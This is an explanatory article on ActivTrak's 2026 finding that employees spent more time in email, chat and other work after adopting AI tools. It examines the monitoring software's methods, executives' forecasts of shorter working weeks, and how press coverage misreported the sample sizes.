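# The ActivTrak findings and the promise that AI would free workers' time

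## What ActivTrak measured and reported

ActivTrak (2026), which sells software for monitoring work on computers, reported in March that employees spent more time in every category of work it measured after they began using artificial intelligence (AI) tools. Their time in email roughly doubled, and their time in chat and messaging grew to about two and a half times its earlier level.

ActivTrak presented the result as correcting a common belief that AI makes the working day lighter and shorter. Journalists reported on the contrast within days, including Burleigh (2026) in the Fortune article *AI promised supreme productivity, but it’s actually straining workloads for employees*.

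### The company and its software

ActivTrak, based in Austin, Texas, sells software that shows employers how their staff spend their time on work computers. By its own count, it had more than a million users at the end of 2025, after a year in which its revenue grew by 26%. More than 9,500 organisations use the product. The company is backed by the investment firms Elsewhere Partners, Sapphire Ventures and Francisco Partners. Its in-house research division, the ActivTrak Productivity Lab, also advises customers. Gabriela Mauch heads the Lab and is also the company's chief customer officer. The Lab uses pooled, anonymised customer data, so everyone in its studies works for an employer that monitors computer use with ActivTrak.

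ActivTrak monitors employees through a small program, which it calls an agent, that runs in the background on each employee's computer. It defines activity as mouse movement, mouse clicks and key presses in the active window. For each activity, the agent logs the program or website, the time the employee opened it and how long they stayed. Employers who pay for more detail can also see window titles, full web addresses and screenshots. The agent does not use the camera or log which keys people press. ActivTrak also says it does not read or count emails. A reported rise in email is therefore a rise in time spent in email programs, and the number of messages could have risen or fallen.

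People read documents and listen in meetings without touching the keyboard, so the software uses time limits to distinguish them from people who have left their desks. ActivTrak's *Glossary*, a help page for customers, states that after two minutes without input the software stops counting active time and starts counting passive time. After five minutes it stops counting altogether. If someone leaves their desk for 15 minutes, the software records the first two minutes as active, the next three as passive and the last ten as a break. Employers can change these default limits. They can also connect staff calendars, which adds in-person meetings and phone calls to a separate measure called work time, but not to the productive time in ActivTrak's headline figures.

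ActivTrak also labels every application and website as productive, unproductive or undefined. According to its *Activity Classification*, an automatic system labels over 90% of activity, measured by duration, using anonymised data from other customers and what is usual for a given role or industry. Employers can change a label for the whole company or for one team, so a social media site can count as productive for marketing and unproductive for engineers. Because the label applies to the application, an hour in a spreadsheet counts as an hour of productive time regardless of how much work the employee finishes.

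### What ActivTrak sells

The March report introduced the term "AI measurement gap" for the difference between how widely organisations have adopted AI and how well they can measure its effects. Its evidence included a survey of ActivTrak's customers at 164 companies. Of the respondents, 71% said they were using or piloting AI tools across teams, and half said they did not measure AI's effect on their workforce.

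ActivTrak sells a product for closing that gap. When the company announced its results for 2025, its plans for the coming year included both new analytics for measuring the effect of AI and the 2026 *State of the Workplace* report. ActivTrak (2026) announced the product, a paid add-on called AI Insights, on 8 April, four weeks after the report came out, and cited the report's figures in the announcement. Selected customers could buy it from 29 May, according to ActivTrak's *Release Notes* (2026). The March report found no evidence that AI was freeing capacity. On its product page, ActivTrak offers customers a way to find out how much time AI saves them and whether it frees capacity in their own case. Sarah Altemus, who manages the Productivity Lab, goes from the report's findings to the measurement gap and then to the coming dashboard in a single article, *What 443M Hours of Work Data Tells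 Us About AI Adoption* (2026).

The company thus gains if employers believe they cannot tell how AI is affecting work. It is less clear that the company gains more from one answer than the other, because employers who fear that AI is adding work and employers who hope it is saving time both have a reason to buy the add-on.

### The report and its samples

ActivTrak published the fifth annual edition of *State of the Workplace* on 11 March 2026. It covers more than 443 million hours of computer activity by 163,638 employees at 1,111 companies, from 1 January 2023 to 31 December 2025. The companies range from small businesses to large enterprises and operate in more than 23 industries, including finance, insurance, law, construction and cloud services.

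Most of the findings come from this main sample, but the one that made the news comes from a subset of 10,584 users at 376 companies, according to a footnote in *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026), ActivTrak's press release for the report. The subset has about 6% as many people as the main sample and a third as many companies. ActivTrak compared the 180 days before these users adopted AI with the 180 days after. ActivTrak does not say how it chose them or how much use of an AI tool counted as adoption.

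The report contains two kinds of comparison over time. The before-and-after comparison compares each person's activity before and after their own starting date. The trend figures compare the whole monitored workforce of 2023 with that of 2025, including both AI users and non-users, and they also reflect anything else that changed at those companies over the period.

### What the terms mean

The report defines several everyday terms narrowly. The workday is the time between the first and last activity on an employee's computer, so someone who starts at 7 a.m. and finishes at 6 p.m. has an eleven-hour workday, even if they took a long lunch. Total time is the average time an employee spends on a computer screen. Productive time is the part of total time spent on applications and sites labeled productive.

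ActivTrak divides productive time into three components. Collaboration is time in meeting, chat and messaging applications. Multitasking is time in productive applications with frequent switching between them. Focus time is the remaining time, spent on a single task without interruption, switching or collaboration. ActivTrak also reports "focus efficiency", which is focus time as a percentage of total time.

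In 2025, employees averaged 6 hours 36 minutes of productive time a day, including 52 minutes of collaboration and 1 hour 33 minutes of multitasking. The remaining 4 hours 11 minutes or so was focus time. Productive time made up 95% of total time, so total time was just under seven hours. The average workday, measured from the first activity to the last, was 8 hours 44 minutes, so the software did not count roughly an hour and three quarters of it. This gap includes lunch, breaks and conversations away from the desk.

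Utilisation compares an employee's productive hours with a daily goal that the employer sets. People within a certain percentage of the goal have "healthy" utilisation, people above that range are overutilised, and people below it are underutilised. The report's glossary gives the percentage only as "X%", but *Workload Balance*, ActivTrak's guide for managers, gives a default of 20%. ActivTrak sets the default goal at seven productive hours a day for accounts opened after September 2024 and at six for older ones. With a goal of seven hours, an employee becomes overutilised at 8 hours 24 minutes of productive time and underutilised at 5 hours 36 minutes. With a goal of six, the limits are 7 hours 12 minutes and 4 hours 48 minutes, so an employee with seven and a half productive hours would be overutilised at a company with this goal but healthy at one with a seven-hour goal.

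ActivTrak classifies employees as at risk of burnout if they spend more than 75% of the year overutilised, and at risk of disengagement if they spend more than 75% of it underutilised. It calculates both from hours measured against a goal, without asking employees how they feel.

### The results

The table gives the before-and-after comparison first, then the trends for all employees. The percentages are relative changes. For example, the share of employees at risk of disengagement rose four percentage points, from 19% to 23%, which ActivTrak reports as a 23% increase.

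| Measure | Change | Level |
|---|---|---|
| *Before and after adopting AI (10,584 users, 180 days each way)* | | |
| Time in email | +104% | not given |
| Time in chat and messaging | +145% | not given |
| Time in business-management tools | +94% | not given |
| Collaboration time | +5% | not given |
| Stated range for all work categories | +27% to +346% | not given |
| Categories that decreased | none | |
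| *All employees, 2023 to 2025 (163,638 employees)* | | |
| Workday | −2% | 8h 53m to 8h 44m |
| Productive time per day | +5% (19 minutes) | 6h 17m to 6h 36m |
| Average focused session | −9% | 14m 23s to 13m 7s |
| Employees with healthy work patterns | +13% | 66% to 75% |
| Employees at burnout risk | −22% | to 5% |
| Employees at disengagement risk | +23% | 19% to 23% |
| Productive hours on Saturdays | +46% | 3h 10m to 4h 37m |
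| Productive hours on Sundays | +58% | 2h 30m to 3h 58m |

ActivTrak published percentages for the before-and-after comparison but not the minutes behind them. It also left most of the categories unnamed, including those with the smallest and largest increases, so it is unclear which activity grew by 346%. The same list shows collaboration time rising by 5%, although the company gives 27% as the smallest increase in any category, and ActivTrak does not explain the discrepancy.

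ActivTrak concludes: "The data is unambiguous: AI does not reduce workloads." It describes AI as a layer on top of existing work and suggests that high-performing employees are adopting the tools and doing more. The agent does not record workload in the ordinary sense, meaning the amount of work a person is expected to do.

Among employees as a whole, the workday became nine minutes shorter while productive time became 19 minutes longer, which ActivTrak calls a denser day. The average first activity moved from 8:02 to 7:48 a.m. Given the length of the workday, this means the average day ended at about 4:32 p.m., compared with about 4:55 before.

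The 19 extra minutes are the net result of 13 more minutes of collaboration a day, 10 more of multitasking and 4 fewer of focus time. Focus efficiency fell from 63% to 60%, the lowest of the three years. But "productive sessions", which end when an employee turns to something unrelated to work, lengthened from about 24 minutes to about 27. So people worked for longer at a stretch and switched tasks more often within it.

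The weekend figures are per-worker averages of how long people work on a Saturday or Sunday. The 2026 report does not say how many people work at weekends, but a year earlier, ActivTrak's *Employees Are More Productive, Working Shorter Days With Increased Efficiency* (2025) put the share at 5% of employees. Weekend work also started earlier, with the Saturday start moving from 8:35 to 7:11 in the morning, though ActivTrak warns that time-zone conversion may have distorted some of these times.

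Burnout risk fell by 22% to 5%, which ActivTrak calls a genuine win, so it must have started at a little over 6%. The share of overutilised employees fell further, from 12% to 7%. The share of underutilised employees also fell, from 22% to 18%, even though the share at risk of disengagement rose. Disengagement risk varied widely by industry, with 14% of employees at risk in insurance and 64% in education.

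### Users, non-users and time spent in AI tools

By 2025, 80% of the employees in the main sample used AI tools, up from 53% in 2023. The share of total hours spent in these tools rose from 0.1% to 0.8%, which is a little over three minutes in a day with just under seven hours of screen time. Among AI users, 57% spent less than 1% of their hours in the tools. Still, on average 92% of each month's users used AI again the next month, and only 9% had used it in just a single month.

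ActivTrak also compared AI users with non-users. Daily focus time fell by 23 minutes, or 9%, among AI users and hardly changed among non-users. AI users had 9% more days of healthy utilisation than non-users. Among AI users, those who spent between 7% and 10% of their hours in AI tools had the highest "productivity" of any tier, at 95%. The company calls this range a sweet spot and says only 3% of users have reached it. If the 95% refers to productive time as a share of total time, it matches the average ActivTrak reports for the whole workforce.

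### ActivTrak's earlier and later figures

ActivTrak had published a comparison of AI users and non-users before, and it has published two more since. The March 2025 edition used a different sample of 218,900 employees at 777 companies. AI users' workdays were 8 minutes longer than those of non-users, and they spent 17 more minutes on collaboration and 27 fewer minutes on focused work.

The mid-year update *Moving Beyond the Hype* (Altemus, 2026) sorts workers by how deeply they used AI. The Lab followed 120,620 users at 1,009 organisations from the last quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. AI users logged 6 hours 34 minutes of productive time a day and non-users 6 hours 17 minutes, and the gap of about 17 minutes held steady over the three quarters. People who used AI daily for particular tasks had an average workday of 7 hours 5 minutes. The average was shorter, at 6 hours 46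 minutes, for the 2% of workers who had built AI into their workflows, using it frequently and spending more than a tenth of their active time in AI tools. Altemus takes this as a strong sign that deep use of AI is associated with real time savings.

The update is hard to reconcile with the March report. Its three groups of AI users make up about 43% of the workforce, whereas 80% of employees used AI in the March report. Healthy utilisation also seems to have a different meaning in the update, since Human Resources Director's *Most organisations not yet seeing AI-driven work transformation* (2026) describes it as four to nine productive hours a day.

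In late October ActivTrak published *AI Users Have Workdays Up to 90 Minutes Longer Than Non-Users* (2026), based on a much smaller group. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that this group included more than 9,100 employees at over 450 companies, observed from April to September. Non-users' active workdays averaged 7.6 hours, while those of heavy AI users averaged between 8.4 and 9.1 hours, or 48 to 90 minutes longer. The heavy users also worked more after hours and were interrupted more often. Both later studies compare different people, so neither can show how long the heavy users' days were before they took up AI.

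## What executives promised about AI and working time

ActivTrak contrasted its findings with the assumption that AI makes the workday lighter and shorter. That assumption covers three different predictions: that AI will take over routine tasks and leave time for better work, that it will shorten the working day or week, and that it will make work optional. An accountant whose software takes over data entry may spend the saved hour advising clients, without going home any earlier. With a four-day week, she would have an extra day off but still need the job. If work were optional, she could quit and still pay her bills.

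The executives whom journalists quoted alongside ActivTrak's figures made forecasts and conditional claims about working time, but no commitments. A forecast is what the speaker expects to happen, while a conditional claim is about what would happen if something else came first, such as much more capable AI. A commitment is an employer's promise to act, for example by cutting staff hours without cutting pay.

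### Relief from routine tasks

The most modest prediction is about tasks and makes no claim about the length of the week. In Altemus's wording, AI would replace large chunks of work and free up hours for "high-value tasks". Steve Hasker, whose company sells AI software to lawyers and accountants, similarly wrote in the foreword to Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) that organisations could use AI to automate mundane tasks and give professionals more time for their clients. He also mentioned work-life balance as a benefit, but he expected AI to increase demand for professional services, which would give the same people more to do.

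Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicted that AI would increase how much people could do, which would not necessarily shorten their hours. Journalists nevertheless cited his remark that AI would make people "superhuman" next to forecasts of three-day weeks. *Top Google exec says AI will rival humans in just 5 years* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he was responding, in an interview with the magazine *Wired*, to the fear that AI would wipe out jobs. He said that new technology generally leads to new and better jobs, and that AI tools would "supercharge our productivity and actually almost make us a little bit superhuman".

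Hassabis predicted an "era of radical abundance" if "everything goes well", and thought it might begin in 2030. By February 2026 he expected a renaissance only after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years, according to *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

### The forecasts ActivTrak chose to test

ActivTrak chose to test two numerical survey results, one from the consultancy McKinsey and one from Thomson Reuters, rather than any executive's prediction of a shorter week.

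Altemus quotes McKinsey as finding that employees believe "AI will replace 30% of their work in the next year", and contrasts this with ActivTrak's finding that most AI users spent less than 1% of their hours in AI tools. But *Superagency in the workplace*, the January 2025 McKinsey report she quotes, describes employees as three times more likely than their leaders realise to believe this. By leaving out the comparison, she makes a belief that some employees held read like the belief of employees in general.

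*Leaders underestimate employees' AI use* reports McKinsey's survey of 3,002 employees and 118 senior executives in the United States in October and November 2024. McKinsey asked when employees would be using generative AI for more than 30% of their daily tasks. Of the employees, 13% said they already were and another 34% expected to be within a year, a total of 47%. A further 37% expected it to take between one and five years, and 7% did not expect it at all.

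The executives guessed that 4% of employees were already using AI this much and that another 16% would be within a year. The share of employees already doing so was about three times the executives' guess, but the share who expected to within a year was a little over twice the guess. McKinsey's own summary mistakenly applies the "three times" to what employees expected within a year. It also changes "use for" to "replace", although a person who uses AI for a task may still do most of it themselves.

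A share of tasks is also different from a share of hours, and the employees had made a prediction about tasks, while ActivTrak measured hours spent in AI tools. Someone who has AI draft three of the day's ten letters is using it for 30% of them. If each draft takes a minute to request, the AI tool is in use for three minutes, less than 1% of a seven-hour day. ActivTrak's figure and the employees' expectation could therefore both be right. The timing of the test was fair, since the year the employees had in mind ended in autumn 2025, just inside the period covered by ActivTrak's data.

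The forecast from Thomson Reuters is closer to a promise about time. Its 2025 report, *The AI Adoption Reality Check*, describes an online survey of 2,275 professionals in law, tax, accounting, risk and related fields, conducted that February and March. Respondents predicted that within a year AI would save each professional who used it an average of five hours a week, or about 240 hours a year. Altemus reports the number correctly but leaves out the deadline, which fell in early 2026, two or three months after ActivTrak's data ended.

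Thomson Reuters' *The data speaks* compares the survey with the previous year's, in which professionals expected AI to save them four hours a week within a year, eight within three years and twelve within five. If the four-hour forecast applies to 2025, ActivTrak's data cover the right period, but they do not measure saved time, which is the difference between how long a task took and how long it would have taken without AI.

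If employers took twelve hours off a 40-hour week, 28 hours would remain, or three and a half days. But the professionals were predicting saved time, which would not necessarily become free time. When Hasker announced the 2025 results, he spoke of a strategy to "redeploy the productivity gains", and Thomson Reuters valued the five hours at $19,000 a year for each professional.

A year later, in the foreword to the 2026 report, Hasker wrote that in many organisations the expected improvements in quality, speed and efficiency "have not yet materialized", and he blamed organisations for failing to change around the technology. Wirth (2026) reports in *Future of Professionals 2026*, a summary of the new survey, that 91% of the more than 1,800 professionals surveyed had felt some gap between the value they expected from AI and the value they got. Wirth gives no new figure for hours saved, so the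 summary does not show whether professionals saved the five hours. Among professionals whose employer had a named AI strategy, 66% said AI was meeting or exceeding their expectations for creating value, compared with 22% where there was no active strategy.

### A shorter week

People predicted that technology would shorten the working week long before AI existed. In 1930 the British economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that by 2030 his contemporaries' grandchildren would work 15 hours a week.

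In *AI will not give you Fridays off*, Schawbel (2026), who has researched the four-day week for seven years, calls Keynes spectacularly wrong. He puts the average American week at 38 hours in 1950 and 34 today, and concludes that nearly a century of technological progress took only four hours off the week. But his figures start twenty years after the forecast. They also come from a 2015 NPR report, so "today" is about a decade old. Even so, Keynes's forecast looks certain to be wrong by a wide margin, because at four hours every 65 years, Americans would need another three centuries to reach the 15 hours he forecast.

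Recent versions of the forecast are mostly vaguer than Keynes's. In 2023, Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said on Trevor Noah's podcast that society might eventually reach a three-day week, but he gave no date or firm number. Fortune (2023) reported that he first wanted freed-up labour to go into better care for older people and smaller school classes, and that leisure would come "if you ever get beyond that".

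Gates made his better-known remarks on *The Tonight Show* in February 2025. *Bill Gates Predicts We Could Have A Two-Day Work Week By 2035* (Carpineti, 2025) quotes them at length. Gates said that over the next decade AI would make expertise, such as good medical advice and tutoring, free and commonplace. He wondered what jobs would be like and asked, "Should we, you know, just work like 2 or 3 days a week?" He called the outcome "a little bit unknown". He replied "Not for most things" when the host, Jimmy Fallon, asked whether we would still need humans.

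In these remarks, Gates was talking about the spread of free expertise when he mentioned a decade, and he raised the two-day week only as a question. Fore (2025), in *Bill Gates says a 2-day work week is coming*, combined them into a prediction that people might work two days a week in ten years. Other journalists repeated the prediction, and by March 2026 it was being treated as a claim that ActivTrak's data could refute.

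Eric Yuan, the founder and chief executive of the video-call company Zoom, arrived at a dated forecast in stages. In June 2025 he asked his audience to imagine "very mature AI technology" and suggested that people might then work "maybe three days, maybe two days" (Fortune, 2025). In September he told *The New York Times* that "every company will support three days, four days a week." *Zoom's CEO agrees with Bill Gates, Jensen Huang, and Jamie Dimon* (Burleigh, 2025) reports that he prefaced this with a condition, "if A.I. can make all of our lives better". He also accepted that some jobs would disappear, including entry-level engineering jobs.

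By April 2026 Yuan had dropped the condition, telling *The Wall Street Journal* that the week would shrink to three days within about five years. According to Fore (2026), in *'I hate working 5 days'*, his reason was that each person would use many digital agents, perhaps thousands, to handle routine work such as answering email and attending meetings. These agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, unlike the monitoring program that ActivTrak also calls an agent. Yuan himself had cut back to five days a week after Zoom went public in 2019, but by October 2024 he was working six again to steer the company towards AI, according to Goldman (2024), in *Zoom's future isn't video, it's AI for work, says CEO Eric Yuan*.

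Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has forecast since 2023 that the working week will eventually shrink. In April 2026 he told CBS News that today's children will "probably" be working three and a half days a week in 30 years, or around 2056. JPMorgan requires its staff to be in the office five days a week. That policy does not contradict a forecast about the next generation, but it shows how little such a forecast commits an executive to do.

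In October 2026 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, described a different route to shorter hours. He told Fox News that some people would decide, "I can support my family working three days a week", and that many couples would manage on one income. Fore (2026) sets out the reasoning in *Jeff Bezos says a 3-day workweek and more single-income households are on...*: AI raises productivity, which makes it easier for people to support themselves, so they choose to work less and employers run short of staff. Bezos set no date for this change, and his prediction does not require any employer to pay five days' wages for three days' work.

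The AI company OpenAI came closer to a plan. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper published in April, proposed incentives for employers and unions to try a 32-hour, four-day week for a limited period. Pay, output and service levels would stay the same. If the trial worked, the hours saved would become a permanently shorter week, paid leave or both. The proposal was advice to others, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the paper a starting point and not a prescription, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

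Some employers have committed to giving workers more free time, though not because of AI. Schawbel describes a trial in which 33 businesses put more than 900 workers on a four-day week for six months at full pay. None of the businesses planned to go back to five days.

### Optional work

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, went furthest. On 19 November 2025, on a panel at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, he answered a question about the long-term effect of robots and AI on the workforce. According to Fox Business' *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*, he said he did not know what "long term" meant, "maybe it's 10, 20 years or something like that", and predicted that "work will be optional". He compared a job to a vegetable garden, which some people keep for pleasure although they could buy vegetables in a shop. He added that getting to that point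 would take "a lot of work".

Eleven days later, on the podcast *People by WTF*, he narrowed his estimate, predicting that work would be optional in less than 20 years and "maybe even as little as 10 or 15 years" (Coacci, 2025, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won't have to work*). Together, the two statements put the date somewhere between 2035 and 2045.

In her March 2026 article on ActivTrak, Burleigh gave the period as 10 to 15 years, the optimistic end of the podcast version, and followed it with a quotation from the forum. She also wrote, incorrectly, that the forum took place "this year". The error may come from Rogelberg's (2025) *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional*, which Fortune published in November 2025. A later copy of that article is dated January 2026 but still describes the forum as happening "this week".

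Musk's prediction depends on continued progress in AI and robotics, and Fortune (2026) describes a future with millions of robots in the workforce. The prediction also depends on people having an income without a job, which Musk expects a "Universal High Income" to provide. He has a commercial interest in the robots, since Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus and he expects such machines to become the biggest product ever.

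### Executives who expected people to be busier

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, was on the same panel as Musk and agreed that AI would make mundane and arduous tasks simple, according to eWeek's *Jensen Huang and Elon Musk Say AI Will Rewrite Work* (2025). But he doubted that this would lead to leisure, because he thought people would use the time to pursue more of their ideas.

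Huang had said much the same in August 2025, when a television interviewer asked about the four-day week. Fortune (2025) reported his reply that AI would "probably" bring it about, but that "we are going to be busier in the future than now". Gizmodo quoted him explaining that work that used to take a long time now gets done quickly, and most companies have more ideas than they can pursue. Both predictions could hold if people did more in each of the four days, which would be a rise in work density. Headlines that listed Huang among the believers in a shorter week left out his prediction that people would be busier.

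In April 2026 he applied the idea to AI agents. *Nvidia CEO says that AI agents will make workers busier than ever* (Burleigh, 2026) quotes him telling an audience at Stanford that agents harass and micromanage their users, "and you're busier than ever". Yuan's forecast of a three-day week, also based on AI agents, had appeared eleven days earlier.

Altman expressed a view similar to Huang's in July. On the podcast *Relentless* he said the long-standing promise that technology would give people more leisure had not come true at scale, and added, "I don't expect AI to change that." He thought people would be "much busier than we thought we were supposed to be", even with AI far beyond human ability, and that they would complain about it but secretly be happy. Tangermann (2026), in *Sam Altman Says Even the Power of AI Will Never Lead to...*, treats this as part of a wider change in what technology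 executives say about AI and working time. Altman's prediction is in some tension with OpenAI's proposal for four-day week trials three months earlier, though someone who doubts that shorter weeks will come about by themselves has a reason to want a policy for them. Not all executives changed their message, since Bezos made his prediction of three-day weeks in October.

### What would count against each prediction

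A prediction can fail only once its date has arrived, and most of these dates are years away.

| Prediction | Due | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 47% of employees use AI for more than 30% of their tasks (McKinsey's survey) | Late 2025 | A count of tasks showing that far fewer do |
| AI saves professionals five hours a week (Thomson Reuters' survey) | Early 2026 | AI users need about as long as before for the same work |
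| A 15-hour week (Keynes) | 2030 | Average hours remain far above 15 |
| A three-day week (Yuan) | 2031 | Full-time staff still work four or five days where agents are common |
| Optional work (Musk) | 2035 to 2045 | Most people still need wages to live on |
| A three-and-a-half-day week (Dimon) | About 2056 | Full-time staff still work four or five days |
| A two- or three-day week (Gates, Bezos) | No date | Nothing, until someone sets a date |

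The prediction about routine tasks is the easiest to test now, because people already use AI for such tasks. A good test would time the same work with and without AI, then record how people used any time saved. The doubling of email time counts against the idea that AI was already relieving these users of email. Without a count of messages, though, it does not show whether each one took less time to write.

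The relevant measure of a shorter week is hours per full-time employee at unchanged pay. Average hours across an economy could fall because more people work part-time, and total hours could fall because people lose their jobs, which Yuan expects to happen to some. ActivTrak's workday length is also the wrong measure. If it is averaged only over the days people work, it would not change at a company that gave everyone Fridays off.

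ActivTrak's data are even less useful for testing Musk's prediction that work will become optional. Everyone in the sample has a job, and the software does not record who could afford to leave. A test would require data on household incomes, particularly on how many working-age people could live comfortably without wages.

The data that made the news also end in December 2025, before Yuan and Huang made their 2026 predictions about agents, and mostly describe an earlier kind of AI use. Altemus reports that employees used the chatbot ChatGPT 27 times as much as the next most popular assistant, the coding tool Cursor. Typing questions into a chatbot for three minutes a day is a poor guide to working with a thousand agents that answer email. Figures from 2025 also cannot refute Musk's view of life after superintelligence or confirm Altman's more pessimistic one.

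Early figures can still test the reasoning behind a long-range forecast. If AI use alone gradually shortened the week, the hours of people who adopted AI should already have begun to fall relative to those of similar colleagues who had not. If their hours held steady or rose, a forecaster could still expect a three-day week by 2031, but would have to name another cause, such as much better agents or a decision by employers.

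## How the press told the story

*The Wall Street Journal* covered ActivTrak's report on the day it came out, 11 March 2026. ActivTrak's page of news coverage lists the headline as "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense." Other outlets followed over the next week, and several relied on the *Journal*. The retellings described a comparison of 10,584 people as a comparison of 164,000, and mostly left out the report's more encouraging findings.

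### The contrast in ActivTrak's own text

The contrast journalists drew between hopes for AI and the data came from ActivTrak itself. ActivTrak (2026) opened the report with a "prevailing assumption" that AI makes the workday lighter, shorter and more manageable, then said its data showed something else. In the next paragraph, the company conceded part of the assumption: "Workdays are shorter, yes." In the press release, it wrote "Despite expectations that AI would reduce workloads" without specifying whose expectations it meant. Neither text names an executive who had promised lighter work.

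The same report could have supported a more cheerful story. ActivTrak wrote that "by conventional measures, the workplace is improving", and that its figures on the length of workdays and productive sessions fitted a narrative of "working smarter, not harder". In ActivTrak's *2026 State of the Workplace* (2026), a blog post introducing the report, Altemus found "a more complicated story" in the data than the usual assumption, and headed one section "Burnout is down. Disengagement is rising."

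But the company led its press release with acceleration. It mentioned the shorter workday in a subordinate clause in the first paragraph, and the fall in burnout risk much further down, in a list of findings. A journalist who read only the top would have come away with roughly the story most outlets ran.

### From the Journal to other outlets

Much of what other journalists wrote came from two interviews in the Journal. One was with Mauch, the head of ActivTrak's Productivity Lab, who said that AI does create efficiency, but that "the capacity it frees up immediately gets repurposed into doing other work". The other was with Aruna Ranganathan of the University of California, Berkeley, who led a separate study of AI use at one technology company.

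Mauch's remark spread quickly. Small (2026) repeated it on 12 March in *AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier*, an article in the business magazine Entrepreneur. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site that publishes in Russian and English, also repeated it in *Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption*, dated the same day. Landymore used it in *AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever* on the technology site Futurism, crediting the Journal throughout.

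The remark is hard to reconcile with the report, in which ActivTrak found "no evidence that AI frees capacity at this time". The company also wrote that capacity freed by the fall in overload tends to turn into disengagement, leaving people with too little to do. Mauch may have meant that other work fills the freed time too quickly for the software to record a gap, but then the data cannot be her evidence that AI freed the time. ForkLog printed her remark and the "no evidence" finding in the same article without comment.

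ActivTrak lists more coverage from the same week. Forbes ran "AI Was Supposed To Free Workers. Instead, It's Burying Them In Busywork" on 12 March, and Inc. followed a day later with "AI Is Boosting Productivity—but Data Shows Employee Workloads Are Getting Heavier". Bloomberg's headline was about the need to redesign jobs. On 16 March the writer Cal Newport, known for his book *Deep Work*, discussed the Journal's article on his own site. In *Why Hasn't AI Made Work Easier?*, he treats the findings as the latest case of a pattern he had already seen with email, mobile computing and video calls, in which people expect a technology to free up time but end up busier.

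The story was also covered outside the United States. Williams (2026) wrote *AI speeds up workdays but doesn't lighten workloads* for IT Brief New Zealand. On the Russian site Lifehacker.ru, Копылова called a shorter working week through AI an unattainable dream for now in *6 причин, почему ИИ заставляет нас работать больше* ("6 reasons why AI makes us work more"). She drew mainly on the Berkeley study and cited ActivTrak's as a larger study with similar results. Her reasons for the extra work, such as employees taking on tasks they would once have delegated, come from the Berkeley researchers and other sources, since ActivTrak's software does not record why people open an application.

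The table compares four of the articles. Mauch is the only ActivTrak executive in any of them.

| Article | Headline | Figures kept | Figures left out | Executives quoted or cited | Claims added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, Entrepreneur, 12 March | "AI Was Supposed to Make Work Easier" | Email and messaging more than doubled; business software +94%; focus −9% | 10,584 users; non-users' steady focus; shorter workday; lower burnout risk | Mauch | ActivTrak's findings suggest a danger of burnout |
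| ForkLog, 12 March | "Study Reveals Increased Workload Following AI Adoption" | The same three, plus AI adoption and time in AI tools | 10,584 users; non-users' steady focus; shorter workday; lower burnout risk | Mauch | AI users work eight minutes longer |
| Burleigh, Fortune, 13 March | "AI promised supreme productivity, but it's actually straining workloads for employees" | 10,584 users; +27% to +346%; email, chat and business tools; session length −9% | AI users' focus −9%; shorter workday; lower burnout risk | Hassabis, Musk, Yuan | AI strains most employees; burnout and "brain fry", from other studies |
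| Landymore, Futurism | "AI Is Forcing Employees to Work Harder Than Ever" | Email and messaging more than doubled; business software +94%; focus −9% for AI users and steady for non-users | 10,584 users; shorter workday; lower burnout risk | Mauch | Burnout, from Ranganathan; "brain fry", from another study |

### Putting names to the promise

Small wrote that AI "was supposed to handle all the busy work" but did not say who had expected this. Landymore and ForkLog did not name anyone who had promised free time either. Burleigh, by contrast, opened by saying that technology chief executives had promised AI would turn workers into "superhumans" and make work optional. This combines a word from Hassabis with a prediction from Musk, who were talking about different things. She next wrote that "so far, the opposite has been true for most", then quoted Musk on optional work and Yuan on a three-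 or four-day week.

ActivTrak had compared its figures with a general belief and with two surveys that had time frames of about a year. Because the article brought in Musk and Yuan, the same figures seemed to show whether their forecasts had come true, though those forecasts were not yet due.

At the end of March, Supercar Blondie's *New research suggests that AI is making people work harder than ever* added Gates to the story. It said he had a "theory" of a two-day week, which ActivTrak's research appeared to "throw on its head", but Gates had only raised the idea as a question.

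In November, Vörös Lóránd reported ActivTrak's later figures for the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus in *Egy tanulmány szerint több időt tölt munkával, aki rendszeresen AI-t használ* ("People who regularly use AI spend more time working, study finds"). The article opened with executives "from Elon Musk to Jensen Huang" who had talked of shorter working weeks. But Huang had also predicted that AI would make people busier, and the longer days among AI users fit that prediction well. The article in effect cast doubt on part of Huang's view with evidence that supported the rest of it.

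### How 10,584 users became 164,000

ActivTrak's most striking numbers, including the doubling of email time, come from the before-and-after comparison of 10,584 users. Small, Landymore, ForkLog and The Donut's *AI is making work more intense, research shows* (2026), a short news item of 18 March, all attributed these results to the full sample of about 164,000 employees. The Donut's item also changed "more than doubled" to "nearly doubled", although email and messaging had both more than doubled.

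The mistake is easy to make because ActivTrak put the size of the full sample in the first paragraph of its press release and the size of the subset in a footnote at the end. Landymore cited the Journal when he described the comparison, and Small and ForkLog both quoted Mauch's interview with the newspaper, so all three may have got the error from there. Burleigh, who quoted from the report itself, gave the right number. Williams did too, and added that the users came from 376 companies.

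ActivTrak could not have compared all 164,000 employees before and after they started using AI, because a fifth were still not using it in 2025. Many of the rest would have started too early or too late. If the comparison drew on the same three years as the main sample, 2023 to 2025, only people who started between about July 2023 and early July 2025 could have had 180 days of data on each side. This may partly explain why the subset is so small.

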